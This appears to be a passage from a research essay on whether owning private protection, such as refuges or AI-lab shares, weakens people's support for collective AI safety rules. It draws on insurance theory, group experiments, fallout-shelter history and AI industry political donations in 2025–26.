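Smaller AI events could meet all four conditions. Suppose a lab employee knows that a model due next month can translate contracts as well as a professional, and the employee's husband, a legal translator, suddenly starts training as a nurse. The release is close, the employee has seen the test results, and the gain from moving early is obvious. Similar releases will affect other professions later, so an observer could check whether such moves tend to come before a fall in pay. Career changes like this could give useful warning of displacement in one occupation at a time, but they wouldn't help anyone judge the chance of a catastrophe.

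## Why might private protection weaken support for collective safety?

A hedge may change what its owner wants, whatever it reveals about the owner's beliefs. Someone who would lose less in a catastrophe also gains less from a rule that makes one less likely. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes self-insurance, which makes a possible loss smaller, from self-protection, which makes it less likely. A fire extinguisher is self-insurance because it limits the damage once a fire has started, while a burglar alarm is self-protection because it deters thieves.

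A refuge is self-insurance for one household, while an effective safety rule lowers the chance of catastrophe for everyone. *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity* applies this distinction to the security of countries. A state that builds shelters for its leaders reduces its own losses in a catastrophe. If it instead signs an agreement to slow AI development, it also lowers the risk for its neighbours.

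Whether ordinary insurance discourages prevention depends on what the insurer can see. If a house insured for $200,000 has a 1% chance of burning down in a year, a fair premium is $2,000. New wiring would halve the risk. An insurer that knows about the wiring can halve the premium, which gives the owner a reason to install it. If the insurer can't tell, the owner pays $2,000 either way and has little reason to bother. Ehrlich and Becker expected insurance usually to discourage prevention in that situation. In a passage quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, they explain that its main effect would be "to narrow the differences between incomes in different states", meaning between the good outcome and the bad one.

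A refuge is like an insurance policy from a company that can't tell how likely a loss is. The builder charges the same whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 10%, and gives no refund if a treaty makes the world safer.

Ehrlich and Becker's well-known result about substitutes, however, concerns market insurance and self-insurance, which both make a loss less severe. They were not writing about refuges and public rules. Pannequin, Corcos and Montmarquette (2016) described their laboratory experiment as the first test of the result. Whether an owner would treat a refuge as a substitute for a safety rule depends on the numbers.

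### How a refuge can change its owner's mind

Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and would reduce a person's welfare by 100 units. A proposed rule would cut the chance to 6% but reduce the person's welfare by 3 units, perhaps by slowing medical progress. Without a refuge, the lower risk is worth 4% of 100, or 4 units, which is more than 3, so the person supports the rule. With a refuge that halves the loss from the catastrophe, the lower risk is worth only 4% of 50, or 2 units, so the same person opposes the rule even though their forecast and values haven't changed.

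More generally, a self-interested person supports the rule if

d × L × (1 − h) > k

Here d is how much the rule reduces the chance of catastrophe, L is the loss, h is the fraction of the loss that the hedge removes, and k is the rule's burden on the person. With these numbers, the person opposes the rule once the refuge removes more than a quarter of the loss. If k were only 1, the refuge owner would still support the rule, but less strongly. Refuges therefore matter most for demanding measures, such as a long pause in AI development, and hardly at all for undemanding ones.

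The order of events matters as well. Suppose the refuge costs 4.5:

| What the person has | Cost of refuge | Cost of rule | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Rule only | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Refuge only | 4.5 | 0 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Both | 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 10.5 |

Someone who has not bought a refuge does best with the rule alone. But a legislature may take years to pass the rule, while a builder will sell a refuge today. A person who has already paid for a refuge can only choose between the last two rows, and is better off without the rule. Delay in passing the rule can therefore turn people who would have preferred it into opponents.

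If the catastrophe is human extinction, a refuge doesn't reduce the owner's loss, so the owner supports the rule as much as before. Most rules would reduce a mixture of risks. If three of the four percentage points are extinction risk and one is the risk of a survivable disaster, the rule is worth 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 to the owner, which is still more than it costs. With two points of each, it is worth 2 + 1 = 3, which equals its cost. So a founder who mainly fears extinction has little selfish reason to stop supporting a safety rule after building a bunker.

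### What a lab stake adds

A refuge lowers the benefit of a rule to its owner, while a lab stake can raise the cost. Suppose the person in the example also holds shares in an AI company, and the rule would lower their expected value by 5:

| What the person owns | Benefit of the rule | Cost of the rule | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Refuge | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Lab stake | 4 | 8 | −4 |
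| Refuge and lab stake | 2 | 8 | −6 |

Even a perfect refuge can remove only the benefit of 4. A rule's cost to a shareholder has no such limit, because it grows with the number of shares they own. That cost also applies to rules against extinction, which a refuge doesn't affect.

Suppose a rule cuts everyone's risk of death by four percentage points but takes 5% off the value of an AI company. A founder with a $14.3 billion stake would lose $715 million. If the founder values survival at $5 billion, like the hypothetical billionaire earlier, the extra safety is worth $200 million to them, so they would oppose the rule on selfish grounds. An employee who has $3 million in shares and values survival at $10 million would lose $150,000 but gain safety worth $400,000. If the founder has pledged 80% of their shares to charity and counts only the rest as a personal loss, that loss falls to $143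 million, which is less than the safety is worth to them.

Owning shares in an AI lab doesn't always make someone less willing to accept rules. The shares would probably be worthless after a catastrophe, so a rule that prevents one also protects their value. If a rule cuts the risk of catastrophe by four percentage points, a shareholder can accept a drop of about 4% in the company's value in futures without a catastrophe and not lose on average. Some rules might even raise a leading lab's value. For instance, requiring expensive safety tests that it already performs could keep smaller rivals out of the market.

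When the risk is displacement, people with a stake in AI can both lose more from a rule and benefit less from it. A large enough stake can even turn their loss from displacement into a gain, whereas a refuge can only reduce its owner's loss. In the earlier example based on Chen's model, displacement left a family with $5,000 a year in AI dividends $14,000 worse off. If the family had started with $12,000 in dividends, it would have gained $26,400 in dividends, which is $1,400 more than the wages it lost. That family would have a selfish reason to oppose a measure that made displacement less likely.

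### Exit, voice and inverted quarantine

The people who can afford the best hedges also tend to have the most influence over what governments and companies do. If hedging changed their minds, it could affect AI policy far more than if it changed the minds of a few thousand people picked at random, which would hardly matter. Suppose 1,000 people want a rule, and ten of them have as much influence as the other 990 combined. If those ten buy refuges and lose interest, the rule loses half its backing, although 99% of the people still need it.

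The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with a service can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice), and loyalty makes the second more likely. Hirschman got the idea from Nigeria's railways, which remained inefficient even though lorries were taking their freight. The customers with most reason to demand a better railway had switched to the road and no longer complained. According to Magness's *School Vouchers and the Inverse-Hirschman Scenario*, Hirschman also feared that school vouchers, public money that parents can spend on private schools, would draw the parents who cared most about quality away from declining public schools.

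Leaving a service can also put pressure on it, because a school that loses pupils usually loses money. Private refuges don't put that pressure on AI companies, since a company loses nothing when one of its investors buys a farm in New Zealand.

A refuge is also a less complete exit than a private school. Parents who move their child no longer see the old school's problems, but the owner of a refuge lives in the same world as everyone else until disaster comes. Owners may not reach the refuge in time, and their friends probably have no place in it, so they still have reasons to complain, though weaker ones.

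Hirschman also recognised that being able to leave can strengthen a complaint. A researcher with enough savings to live on can object to an unsafe release without worrying about being dismissed. Such private protection could make insiders more outspoken, but not if the savings are all in the employer's shares.

Magness adds that the effect depends on who leaves. In the American South of the late 1950s and early 1960s, vouchers appealed to white parents who wanted segregated schools, and public schools might have been better off without those parents' influence. Similarly, a founder who retires to a fortified valley may stop lobbying against AI regulation, which would help collective safety.

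Szasz (2007) examined this problem in consumer goods in *Shopping our way to safety*. An ordinary quarantine shuts sick people away to protect the healthy. In what Szasz calls an "inverted quarantine", healthy people shut themselves away from a danger all around them. Someone worried about pesticides, for example, may buy organic food instead of asking for limits on their use. *Combining Social Science and Environmental Health Research for Community Engagement* points out that this may do little to protect farm workers and that it leaves industrial farming unchallenged.

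Szasz's argument differs from the refuge example because he thinks most of this protection is an illusion. In his view, people overestimate how well their purchases protect them, feel safer, and put less pressure on governments to deal with the cause.

In the case of extinction, a useless refuge leaves its owner's support for the rule intact only if the owner knows it is useless. Suppose a bunker gives no protection against a hostile AI, but its owner believes it halves the loss. The rule is worth 4 to the owner, who thinks it is worth only 2 and therefore opposes it. The owner ends up with neither a working refuge nor the rule. Exaggerated sales claims for shelters could therefore harm even people who never buy one, by weakening buyers' support for the rule.

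### Why support might survive

Many private hedges are probably too weak to change their owners' incentives much. The remote compound in the earlier threshold calculation saved its owner in one catastrophe out of five. If a refuge like that removes a fifth of the expected loss, the rule in the example is still worth 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 to the owner, slightly more than its cost. Storing a year's food would reduce the rule's value even less.

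Concern for other people can also outweigh the effect. The refuge owner loses 1 from the rule, while each unprotected person gains 1. Suppose the owner has twenty friends and relatives who won't be in the shelter, and cares about each a tenth as much as about themselves. Their gains count for 20 × 0.1 = 2, which exceeds the owner's loss and restores their support. Caring about each of 8 billion strangers only a billionth as much as about themselves would add another 8. Few people add up other people's interests this precisely, but a little altruism can have a large effect on support when a measure protects everybody.

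Preparing for a disaster may also lead people to take the risk more seriously than they otherwise would. Somebody who replaces air filters every six months is regularly reminded that a pandemic could happen. The refuge owner in the example would support the rule again only if such reminders raised their estimate of its effect from four percentage points to more than six. That is a large increase, though a smaller one would be enough if the refuge were less effective.

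The New Atlantis' *Shop Till You Drop?*, a review of Szasz's book, objects that people can protect themselves and still support public action. Public health campaigns urged people to use sunscreen, and governments still restricted the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. But sunscreen is cheap and only partly effective, so the example fits the argument about weak hedges. It is less informative about what people would do with strong ones.

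A stake in a lab can also give an investor influence. An investor with a board seat can press the company to delay a release, and Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz said they invested in Anthropic because of safety. But this influence helps only if the investor uses it and the company listens, and Tallinn thought his own attempt had failed.

Hedgers may support safety measures more than other people do because they were more worried to begin with. Suppose a worried person thinks the rule would cut the risk by eight percentage points and buys a refuge that halves the loss. The rule is then worth 4 to them, and they support it. An unworried person without a refuge, who thinks the rule would cut the risk by only two points, values it at 2 and opposes it. A survey would show more support among refuge owners, even though owning a refuge had halved the rule's value to them. A fair test has to compare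 people who were equally worried before they bought anything, or follow the same people before and after.

### When uninsured people block AI

A lack of insurance can also lead people to oppose something beneficial. Chen's paper extends its model of share prices to examine when a household that can't insure itself against displacement would stop AI development altogether, even though continuing it would benefit society as a whole.

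In the paper's example, there is a 1% chance each year of a "singularity", the sudden jump in AI productivity described earlier. The household starts with 70% of all consumption, and AI owners have the rest. One singularity in twenty causes extinction. Any other singularity makes the economy half as large again, and the household may do well or badly out of it:

| If AI development goes ahead | Chance, if no extinction | Household's share | Household's consumption |
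|---|---|---|---|
| Good singularity, uninsured | 70% | Rises from 70% to 100% | 2.14 times as much |
| Bad singularity, uninsured | 30% | Falls from 70% to 35% | 0.75 times as much |
| Either kind, fully insured | 100% | Stays at 70% | 1.5 times as much |

The household can veto AI development, but doing so would permanently reduce its consumption by 1%. Without insurance, it uses the veto, although its average consumption after a non-extinction singularity would be 0.7 × 2.14 + 0.3 × 0.75 ≈ 1.7 times what it was before. The household is so averse to risk that an extra dollar would do it about 18 times as much good after a bad singularity as before, so the chance of losing a quarter of its consumption outweighs the larger chance of more than doubling it. If it could buy founders' stakes, it would be 50% richer after either a good or a bad singularity and would let development go ahead.

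However, the uninsured household only narrowly favors a veto. Under the model's equations, it would accept AI if a veto cost 1.5% of consumption instead of 1%, or if its risk aversion were 8 instead of 10. The paper sets risk aversion at 4 for share prices, and at that level the household wouldn't veto AI even if doing so cost nothing.

Chen warns that the general proposition behind the example is wrong as written. It holds only if extinction risk is excluded, which Chen's instructions to the AI agents should have specified. Part of the problem is that the model scores extinction as zero and every possible life as negative, so extinction counts as the best outcome. If extinction counted as a disaster, even a household fully insured against displacement might want to stop AI. In the numerical example, setting the extinction risk to zero changes neither household's decision.

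In both Chen's model and the refuge example, protected people are less willing to make sacrifices to avoid a danger. Insurance looks desirable in Chen's model because it stops people from blocking a technology that would benefit society, but protection looks dangerous in the refuge example because it stops them from supporting a rule that would do the same. Whether this reluctance is good for society depends on whether avoiding the danger is worth what society would give up.

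Kunreuther and Muermann (2007) studied a case more like the refuge, in which one person's precautions also protect others from contamination. People who can't coordinate take too few precautions, because part of the benefit goes to others. Limiting their insurance can help, since a deductible, the first part of a loss that customers pay themselves, gives them a reason to be more careful. Chen's household has the opposite effect on other people, because its precaution deprives AI owners of gains.

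The effect also depends on who is insured. If a government promised every household a share of AI's gains, people might stop objecting to displacement because it would no longer make them poorer. A tax on AI owners could fund that promise. In the larger of Chen's two singularities, a 30% tax on their consumption would leave the household with 3.5 times its original consumption instead of half, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the proceeds. If only founders and investors are insured, they can stop worrying about displacement while everyone else remains exposed to it. Neither arrangement would protect anyone from extinction, so people with a guaranteed share of AI's gains would still have a selfish reason to support rules to prevent it.

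## Did private protection weaken public protection in other fields?

Groups in laboratory experiments often stop cooperating once their members can buy their own protection. *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons* (Gross and De Dreu, 2019) tested this with 160 people in groups of four at Leiden University. The game resembles a village facing a flood, where villagers can build one dam around the village or separate dams around their own houses.

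Each player in a group of four received 100 points over ten rounds. If the group paid 160 points into a shared pool, all four kept whatever they had left. A player could also pay into a private pool that protected only that player. Anyone protected by neither pool lost everything. A fair share of the 160 points was 40, and the price of private protection varied from 40 to 80 points.

When private protection cost 80 points, twice a fair share of the shared solution, 80% of players solved the problem together. When it cost 40, 99% protected themselves, which is understandable because it cost no more than a fair share and didn't depend on anybody else paying. The waste was greatest at prices in between. Groups tended to choose the shared solution only when private protection cost more than about 1.7 times a fair share, so many players paid 50 or 60 points for safety they could have had for 40.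 Across all prices, groups could have saved an average of 45 points by cooperating.

The players who bought private protection were not especially selfish. In a separate task, Gross and De Dreu measured how much money each player would give up to help a stranger. They found no correlation with private spending, although more generous players paid slightly more into the shared pool. Many players may have doubted that their group would reach the target. Only private protection was certain to work, so the experiment can't distinguish that doubt from a preference for independence.

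In a second experiment, players could pay to fine each other. More groups then solved the problem together, but players who relied on the shared pool and players who had chosen private protection fined each other so heavily that groups ended up poorer overall.

### When only some people can afford protection

AI insiders can afford far more than most people, so a later experiment that included groups with unequal resources among their members is more relevant. In *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*, Gross, Veistola and colleagues (2020) studied 50 groups of four. Each group had 360 points per round and needed 180 for the shared solution. In half the groups, every member had 90 points, while in the rest, two members had 120 and two had 60.

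With no private option, 78% of groups solved the problem together. When private protection cost 45 points, again a fair share, none of the equal groups did. The unequal groups still did so 26% of the time, partly because some richer members contributed when they didn't need to.

The points show why the richer members were tempted to leave. If everybody in an unequal group paid half of what they had, the richer members would keep 60 points each and the poorer ones 30. Going private left them with the following:

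| Price of private protection | Richer member keeps | Poorer member keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 45 | Can't afford it |
| 65 | 55 | Can't afford it |
| 55 | 65 | 5 |
| 45 | 75 | 15 |

At 65 points or more, everyone does better with the shared solution. At 55 or less, the richer members do better alone. The two poorer members still do much better with the shared solution, but they have only 120 points between them, so they can't reach 180 without help.

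Richer members also seemed to use private protection as a threat. They withdrew from the shared pool when poorer members paid in less, and the poorer members responded by paying more. In these groups, unlike in the earlier experiment, concern for others helped explain who chose private protection. Richer members who cared less about strangers contributed less to the shared pool, so a poorer member's earnings depended partly on which partners they happened to get.

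After each block of ten rounds, the players also voted on whether to let an outsider decide what everyone paid, which is something like a safety rule. In the unequal groups, 51% of the poorer members and 37% of the richer ones voted for this. The outsiders preferred shared solutions, but they also moved money from rich to poor, so the richer members had a reason to vote no even without private protection. The experiment differs from AI in its low stakes, with players earning about €12 for an hour, and more importantly in that the private protection always worked.

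### Private health insurance

Private health insurance is a less perfect substitute for a public service, but British survey data show that taking it out still makes people less willing to support spending on public health care. The estimated effect got larger when economists allowed for the possibility that attitudes also influence insurance decisions, with people who dislike public spending being more likely to buy insurance.

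One possible reason is that people who worry about their health tend to both buy insurance and favour health spending. A simple comparison of insured and uninsured people would then hide part of the fall in support, just as worried refuge owners could appear to support AI safety rules more than other people. The correction depends on assumptions about why people buy insurance, so it is less convincing than an experiment.

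People with private insurance usually still pay taxes for the public service. Their taxes keep it funded for now, but because they use it less, they may have a reason to vote for a smaller one. Suppose public care costs each taxpayer £2,000 a year, and is worth £3,000 to someone with no insurance but only £1,000 to someone who goes private for most treatments. Only the uninsured person gets more than they pay for. If enough voters went private, a government could win votes by cutting the service, and people who can't afford insurance would lose most.

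Private health insurance may also affect other people's health. Norwegian SciTech News' *Buying your way to better health comes at the expense of others* (2026) describes research by Pål Erling Martinussen and Oda Nordheim, who used data on more than 300,000 people in 20 European countries from 2002 to 2022. They found that a rise in private insurance led to poorer health in the population over time, and that people with the least education fared worse. This is evidence against the idea that private patients improve public care by shortening its queues.

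The Norwegian research covers two decades, which is an advantage over a single survey. However, the same pattern could appear if people buy insurance because public care is already getting worse. Poorer health is also only indirect evidence of lower political support, since private hospitals could be causing it by hiring away public doctors.

### Learning about solar geoengineering

Climate research provides most of the evidence against the theory. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Its opponents fear a "moral hazard", in which people who think there is a technical remedy do less to cut emissions. *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says these opponents are worried about politicians as well as the public.

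Experiments on the public have mostly found no such effect. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced messaging about solar geoengineering does not reduce average support for emissions*, found that messages covering both sides of the argument did not reduce average support for emissions cuts. A much larger test on Facebook, with about 340,000 people, found that mentioning geoengineering mostly neither raised nor lowered people's willingness to support an environmental charity, except when the message came from an extreme source or used an extreme framing. The Facebook test measured what people did rather than what they said, although supporting a charity online can take very little effort.

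*Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* used a laboratory game in which members of unequal groups could cut emissions, deploy geoengineering, or both. Players showed no sign of cutting emissions less when geoengineering was available, and if anything they cut more.

These results differ from those of the Leiden experiments partly because geoengineering isn't private. A player who bought private protection in Leiden was safe whatever happened to the rest of the group. Geoengineering would change the climate for everyone and might damage the ozone layer or shift rainfall, so nobody can use it to escape the shared problem. The climate experiments are better evidence about public remedies for AI disasters, such as national food reserves, than about private protection such as a founder's bunker.

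Fear of moral hazard can do harm. SRM360's *Facts and Myths* lists a 2022 game by Andrews, Delton and Kline in which a leader decided whether to use geoengineering and the other players paid to prevent a climate disaster. The others kept paying when the leader used geoengineering. But leaders expected them to stop, so they often didn't use it even though it would have helped everybody. A government that refused to stockpile food or protective masks for fear of weakening support for AI rules could be making the same mistake.

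None of these experiments tested politicians, or companies that profit from slower emissions cuts. An oil company could use geoengineering as an argument for delay even if voters never changed their minds.

### The fallout-shelter scare of 1961

The closest historical parallel to AI refuges is the American argument over fallout shelters. On 25 July 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, President Kennedy said on television that he hoped to tell every citizen how to protect their family from an attack. American Heritage's *When Bunkers Last In The Backyard Bloom—d* recounts that officials then distributed 22 million copies of a shelter manual. In October Kennedy called on Americans to build private shelters.

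Some supporters of shelters argued that a protected population would let the United States get tough with the Soviet Union without fear of nuclear blackmail. Military experts replied that the Soviet Union could build more and bigger missiles, so a national shelter programme would speed up the arms race.

Americans also argued about what shelter owners owed their neighbours. A hardware dealer in Austin told reporters that he kept four rifles in his shelter to shoot any neighbours who tried to get in. When a Jesuit priest defended such violence as legitimate self-defence, clergy across the country condemned him. Contractors reported that customers had begun to insist on secrecy, and one manufacturer advertised unmarked trucks.

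Very few people built substantial home shelters. There were about 1,500 home shelters when Kennedy took office. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago and had 3.5 million residents, 19 people had applied for a permit to build one by mid-November 1961. A year after the scare began, only 3,500 people nationwide had asked for a federal shelter loan.

Surveys suggest that shelters were more common than this. According to Gizmodo, 1.4% of Americans had one in 1962. *Some Public Views on Civil Defense Programs* (Nehnevajsa, Brodie and colleagues, 1964) put the figure at 2.2% in mid-1963, based on a national sample of 1,434 people. With roughly 55 million households in the United States, that would mean about 1.2 million shelters.

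Many of these owners probably counted something much less than a bunker as a shelter. *The American Public and the Fallout-Shelter Issue* (Levine and Modell, 1964) covers 76 homes whose owners said they had a shelter. About a quarter of the shelters had cost less than $100, and some were just an existing part of the house the owner had chosen as a refuge. Only half were structurally adequate, and only 13 had ventilators.

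### Did shelters change their owners' views?

The 76 homes came from a survey of 1,828 people in nine north-eastern communities in early 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis. Shelter builders were richer, better educated and more involved in their communities. They were also more likely to see armed force as a valid tool of national policy, which critics of shelters would have predicted.

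However, the builders did not favour a preventive attack. They were as willing as other people to support a strong world organisation that could guarantee limits on the use of force, which was the closest thing in the survey to a collective safety measure. Unlike the man in Austin, most builders expected to let in as many neighbours as they could, and only a small minority endorsed using force to keep people out.

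The survey can't show whether having a shelter changed anyone's mind, because the interviews took place after the shelters were built. People who already accepted the use of force may have been more likely to build. Builders may also have worried more about war than their neighbours did, and so started out more supportive of limits on force. If so, their support could have fallen after they built and still matched their neighbours'. A sample of seventy-six homes is also too small to settle the question.

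National surveys covered far more people but asked about shelters in general. Nehnevajsa (1966), in *Americans' Views on Civil Defense in the Cold War Context*, reports the answers of 1,497 people interviewed early that year:

| Effect of fallout shelters | More | Less | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of war | 7.6% | 7.1% | 85.3% |
| Difficulty of getting disarmament | 9.3% | 6.6% | 84.2% |
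| The respondent's own worry about war | 13.1% | 18.3% | 68.6% |

About two thirds also agreed that protecting the population would show an enemy that the United States couldn't be pushed around, but few Americans thought shelters would make war more likely.

Nehnevajsa found that people who fervently wanted disarmament supported civil defence as much as everyone else. People who favoured one type of shelter programme, private or public, also tended to favour the others. Most respondents evidently didn't see shelters as a replacement for disarmament, or private shelters as a replacement for public ones.

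The Office of Civil Defense paid for all three studies, though the 1966 findings on disarmament don't obviously serve its interests. More seriously, public opinion about whether shelters cause wars is not evidence about whether they do. The national samples also contained too few shelter owners to study separately. The 1963 sample had about 32, or 2.2%.

There is even less evidence about leaders. The US government had its own bunkers in these years, and in 1963 it signed a treaty with the Soviet Union and Britain that banned most nuclear tests. The bunkers evidently didn't stop its leaders from agreeing to a collective measure, but we can't know whether unprotected leaders would have agreed to more. Some also feared that a protected public would accept war more readily, but there were never enough shelters to test this.

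### Why support fell in some cases and not others

Three differences between the cases could explain the results: how well the private alternative worked, how much the shared measure burdened people who had that alternative, and how much influence those people had.

| Case | Protection from the alternative | Cost of supporting the shared measure | Influence of those protected | Support for the shared measure |
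|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden experiments | Complete | Points they could have kept | Large, since poorer members needed their money | Fell sharply |
| Private health insurance | Good for many treatments | Taxes | Ordinary voters, often well off | Fell in Britain |
| Solar geoengineering | Uncertain, and not private | Little or nothing in most tests | Ordinary members of the public | Mostly unchanged |
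| Fallout shelters | Poor | Nothing at the time of the interview | Prominent locally, but few in number | No clear difference |

Support for shared protection fell when people had good private protection and still had to pay for the shared kind. This fits the earlier reasoning about refuges, that a hedge leads its owner to oppose a rule only if the hedge removes enough of the loss and the rule requires the owner to give something up. Shelter owners had weak protection, and they gave up nothing by telling an interviewer that they favoured limits on force.

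Losing the support of people with private protection does damage sooner when they can simply stop contributing. In the Leiden game, a player who went private could stop in the next round. Taxpayers with private insurance have to keep paying until a government changes the law, which gives everyone else time to object. Whether the loss of support matters then depends on how much influence these people have. Two richer players could leave a group of four without its shared solution, but a few dozen shelter owners in a small town could hardly affect arms control.

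Four cases can't show which difference matters most, because where private protection was best, supporting the shared measure also cost the most. The way researchers measured support may explain some of the contrast too. Expressing support is easier than contributing money, so shelter owners might have been less supportive of the world organisation if they had had to pay for it. But measurement can't explain all of the contrast, because the British evidence on health insurance also came from an opinion survey.

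A refuge against AI most resembles a fallout shelter, because both give only partial protection. The case of fallout shelters gives little reason to expect that owning a refuge would turn many people against safety rules.

A large stake in an AI lab is more like private health insurance. It could fully replace its owner's wages if AI took their job, and a strict rule could cost the owner more than any health tax. The founders of AI labs also have far more influence than ordinary insured voters. Like the richer players in Leiden, they control something essential to the shared solution, because a pause in AI development works only if the leading companies stop. Measures against job displacement are therefore more likely to lose insiders' support than measures against extinction, which a lab stake can't protect anyone from. An insider who expects extinction is more like a player in the Leiden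 groups that had no private option, 78% of which solved the problem together.

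## Do AI insiders with private hedges support safety measures less?

Evidence from other fields suggests that a lab stake should weaken an insider's support for some safety measures more than a refuge would. A fair test would compare AI insiders who acquired a refuge or lab stake with insiders who had been equally rich and worried about AI but acquired neither. It would track both groups' support for safety measures before and after the first group acquired theirs. Most of this information is private, and outsiders rarely know who owns a refuge or when they bought it. So many lab employees hold shares that there are few unhedged colleagues to compare them with.

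The test would also need many people. If 60% of unhedged insiders and 50% of hedged ones supported a rule, a survey would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 90% and 50%, it would still need about 20 in each group. Only a handful of people have both a documented refuge and a public record on AI rules, so their cases can't settle the question, although they can make some explanations seem more likely than others.

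### What refuge owners have supported

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Sutskever signed it, while Zuckerberg and Thiel did not. Signing didn't commit anyone to a particular rule.

Altman's views on regulation have changed several times, while his supplies, as far as anyone knows, have stayed much the same. In 2015, the year before he listed them, he wrote that governments should regulate superhuman machine intelligence. In May 2023 he asked a US Senate committee for an agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later he told another committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In an October 2026 Reuters interview cited by Huxiu, he argued that society must tolerate some bad things,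 such as hacking and fraud, to get AI's benefits and keep people free to use it. But by November he was praising his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development.

Huxiu treats the interview and the 2016 supplies as a double standard, but Altman had the supplies all along, so they can't explain why his position kept changing. OpenAI's growth into one of the world's most valuable companies could explain the change between 2023 and 2025, but not the one in 2026.

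Zuckerberg has a refuge on Kauai and, through his Meta shares, a stake in an AI lab. In August and September 2025, Meta set up campaign groups to support state politicians who favour light AI rules, and it put about $65 million into the groups. The theory would predict this for someone with both kinds of protection. However, Zuckerberg called warnings of an AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible" in 2017, six years before reporters found the plans for his shelter. If he thinks the danger is small, he would oppose strict rules with or without a shelter.

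Thiel seems to have changed his mind about AI safety after hedging, but the reason he gives is political. He was an early donor to MIRI, the AI safety institute Nate Soares now runs, and gave it more than $1 million in total. By 2025, ten years after he bought land in New Zealand, he was warning in lectures that the Antichrist might come to power by promising to stop dangerous science, and the people he had in mind included prominent critics of AI. He says he fears a world government strong enough to enforce such a halt. Land in New Zealand would offer little protection from such a government.

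Other people have supported private and collective protection at the same time. Sutskever signed the extinction statement weeks before he reportedly talked about a bunker. Around the time FTX-related foundations were considering shelters on Nauru, FTX's charitable fund was giving millions of dollars to work on AI safety and pandemic prevention.

### Lab owners on both sides

The record of what people with lab stakes have supported is much better, because American campaign groups have to report most of their donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz together gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections.

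The money went to opposing sides. Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025 with $100 million, can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that it aimed to defeat candidates who wanted stricter regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) adds that the industry's groups wanted to block state AI rules. A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months after Leading the Future to support stronger rules.

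| Donor | Amount | When | What the recipients want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About $65 million | 2025–26 | Lighter state rules |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $50 million | By October 2026 | Lighter rules |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | 2025 | Lighter rules |
| Anthropic | $40 million | February and July 2026 | Stronger rules |
| Amodei and five Anthropic employees | Over $2.2 million | By July 2026 | Stronger rules |
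| OpenAI employees | Over $200,000, pledged | July 2026 | Stronger rules |

The donors in the table gave about $140 million for lighter rules and $42 million for stronger ones. The real gap is smaller because Public First had other donors. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and only $20 million of that had come from Anthropic.

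Amodei gave $1 million of the $2.2 million, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. For someone with a $14 billion stake, that is like a household with $200,000 in savings giving $14. The donation shows which side he supports, but it is too small to show how much he would give up for it.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that they spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, who lost. They then became much more cautious, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance experts attributed this to AI's unpopularity with voters.

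In July Anthropic (2026) stated that Public First Action could use the company's $40 million in gifts only for public education and policy work, not to influence any candidate's election. This condition may have made little practical difference, because a group that receives $20 million for policy work can spend more of its other money on elections. Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Public First Action gave $3 million to a group backing Bores.

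Owning a stake in a lab therefore doesn't determine which side someone takes, but it may influence which rules they like. Public First's donors want mandatory testing and audits, which might burden smaller rivals more than Anthropic. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle that companies benefit from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Anthropic, however, said it doubled its donation because AI models, including its own, were becoming more powerful and dangerous (Axios, 2026). Both motives could be present, and Anthropic's response to a rule that would clearly burden it more than its rivals would be a better test.

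Brockman's donations show that a stake can also give its owner a reason for restraint. Leading the Future had announced that he and his wife would give $50 million, but in June 2026 he told OpenAI's staff that they had no plans to give more than the first $25 million, because the group had become a distraction for people at the company. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that some employees had criticised the gift as an attempt to block AI regulation. The next month, a group of employees promised $200,000 to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, which claims that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI changed his mind. Their pledge was less than 1% of what Brockman had already given, but he needs OpenAI's employees to build the models that make his company valuable.

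Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both early investors in Anthropic, signed the 2023 statement. Tallinn has given tens of millions of dollars to reduce risks, including those from AI, and Moskovitz and his wife have funded AI safety research on an even larger scale through Open Philanthropy. Their support is hard to reconcile with the idea that owning a stake in a lab stops people from worrying about AI. But both men were worried about AI before they invested, so we can't tell whether they would have supported even stricter measures without the shares.

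### Resignations and equity at risk

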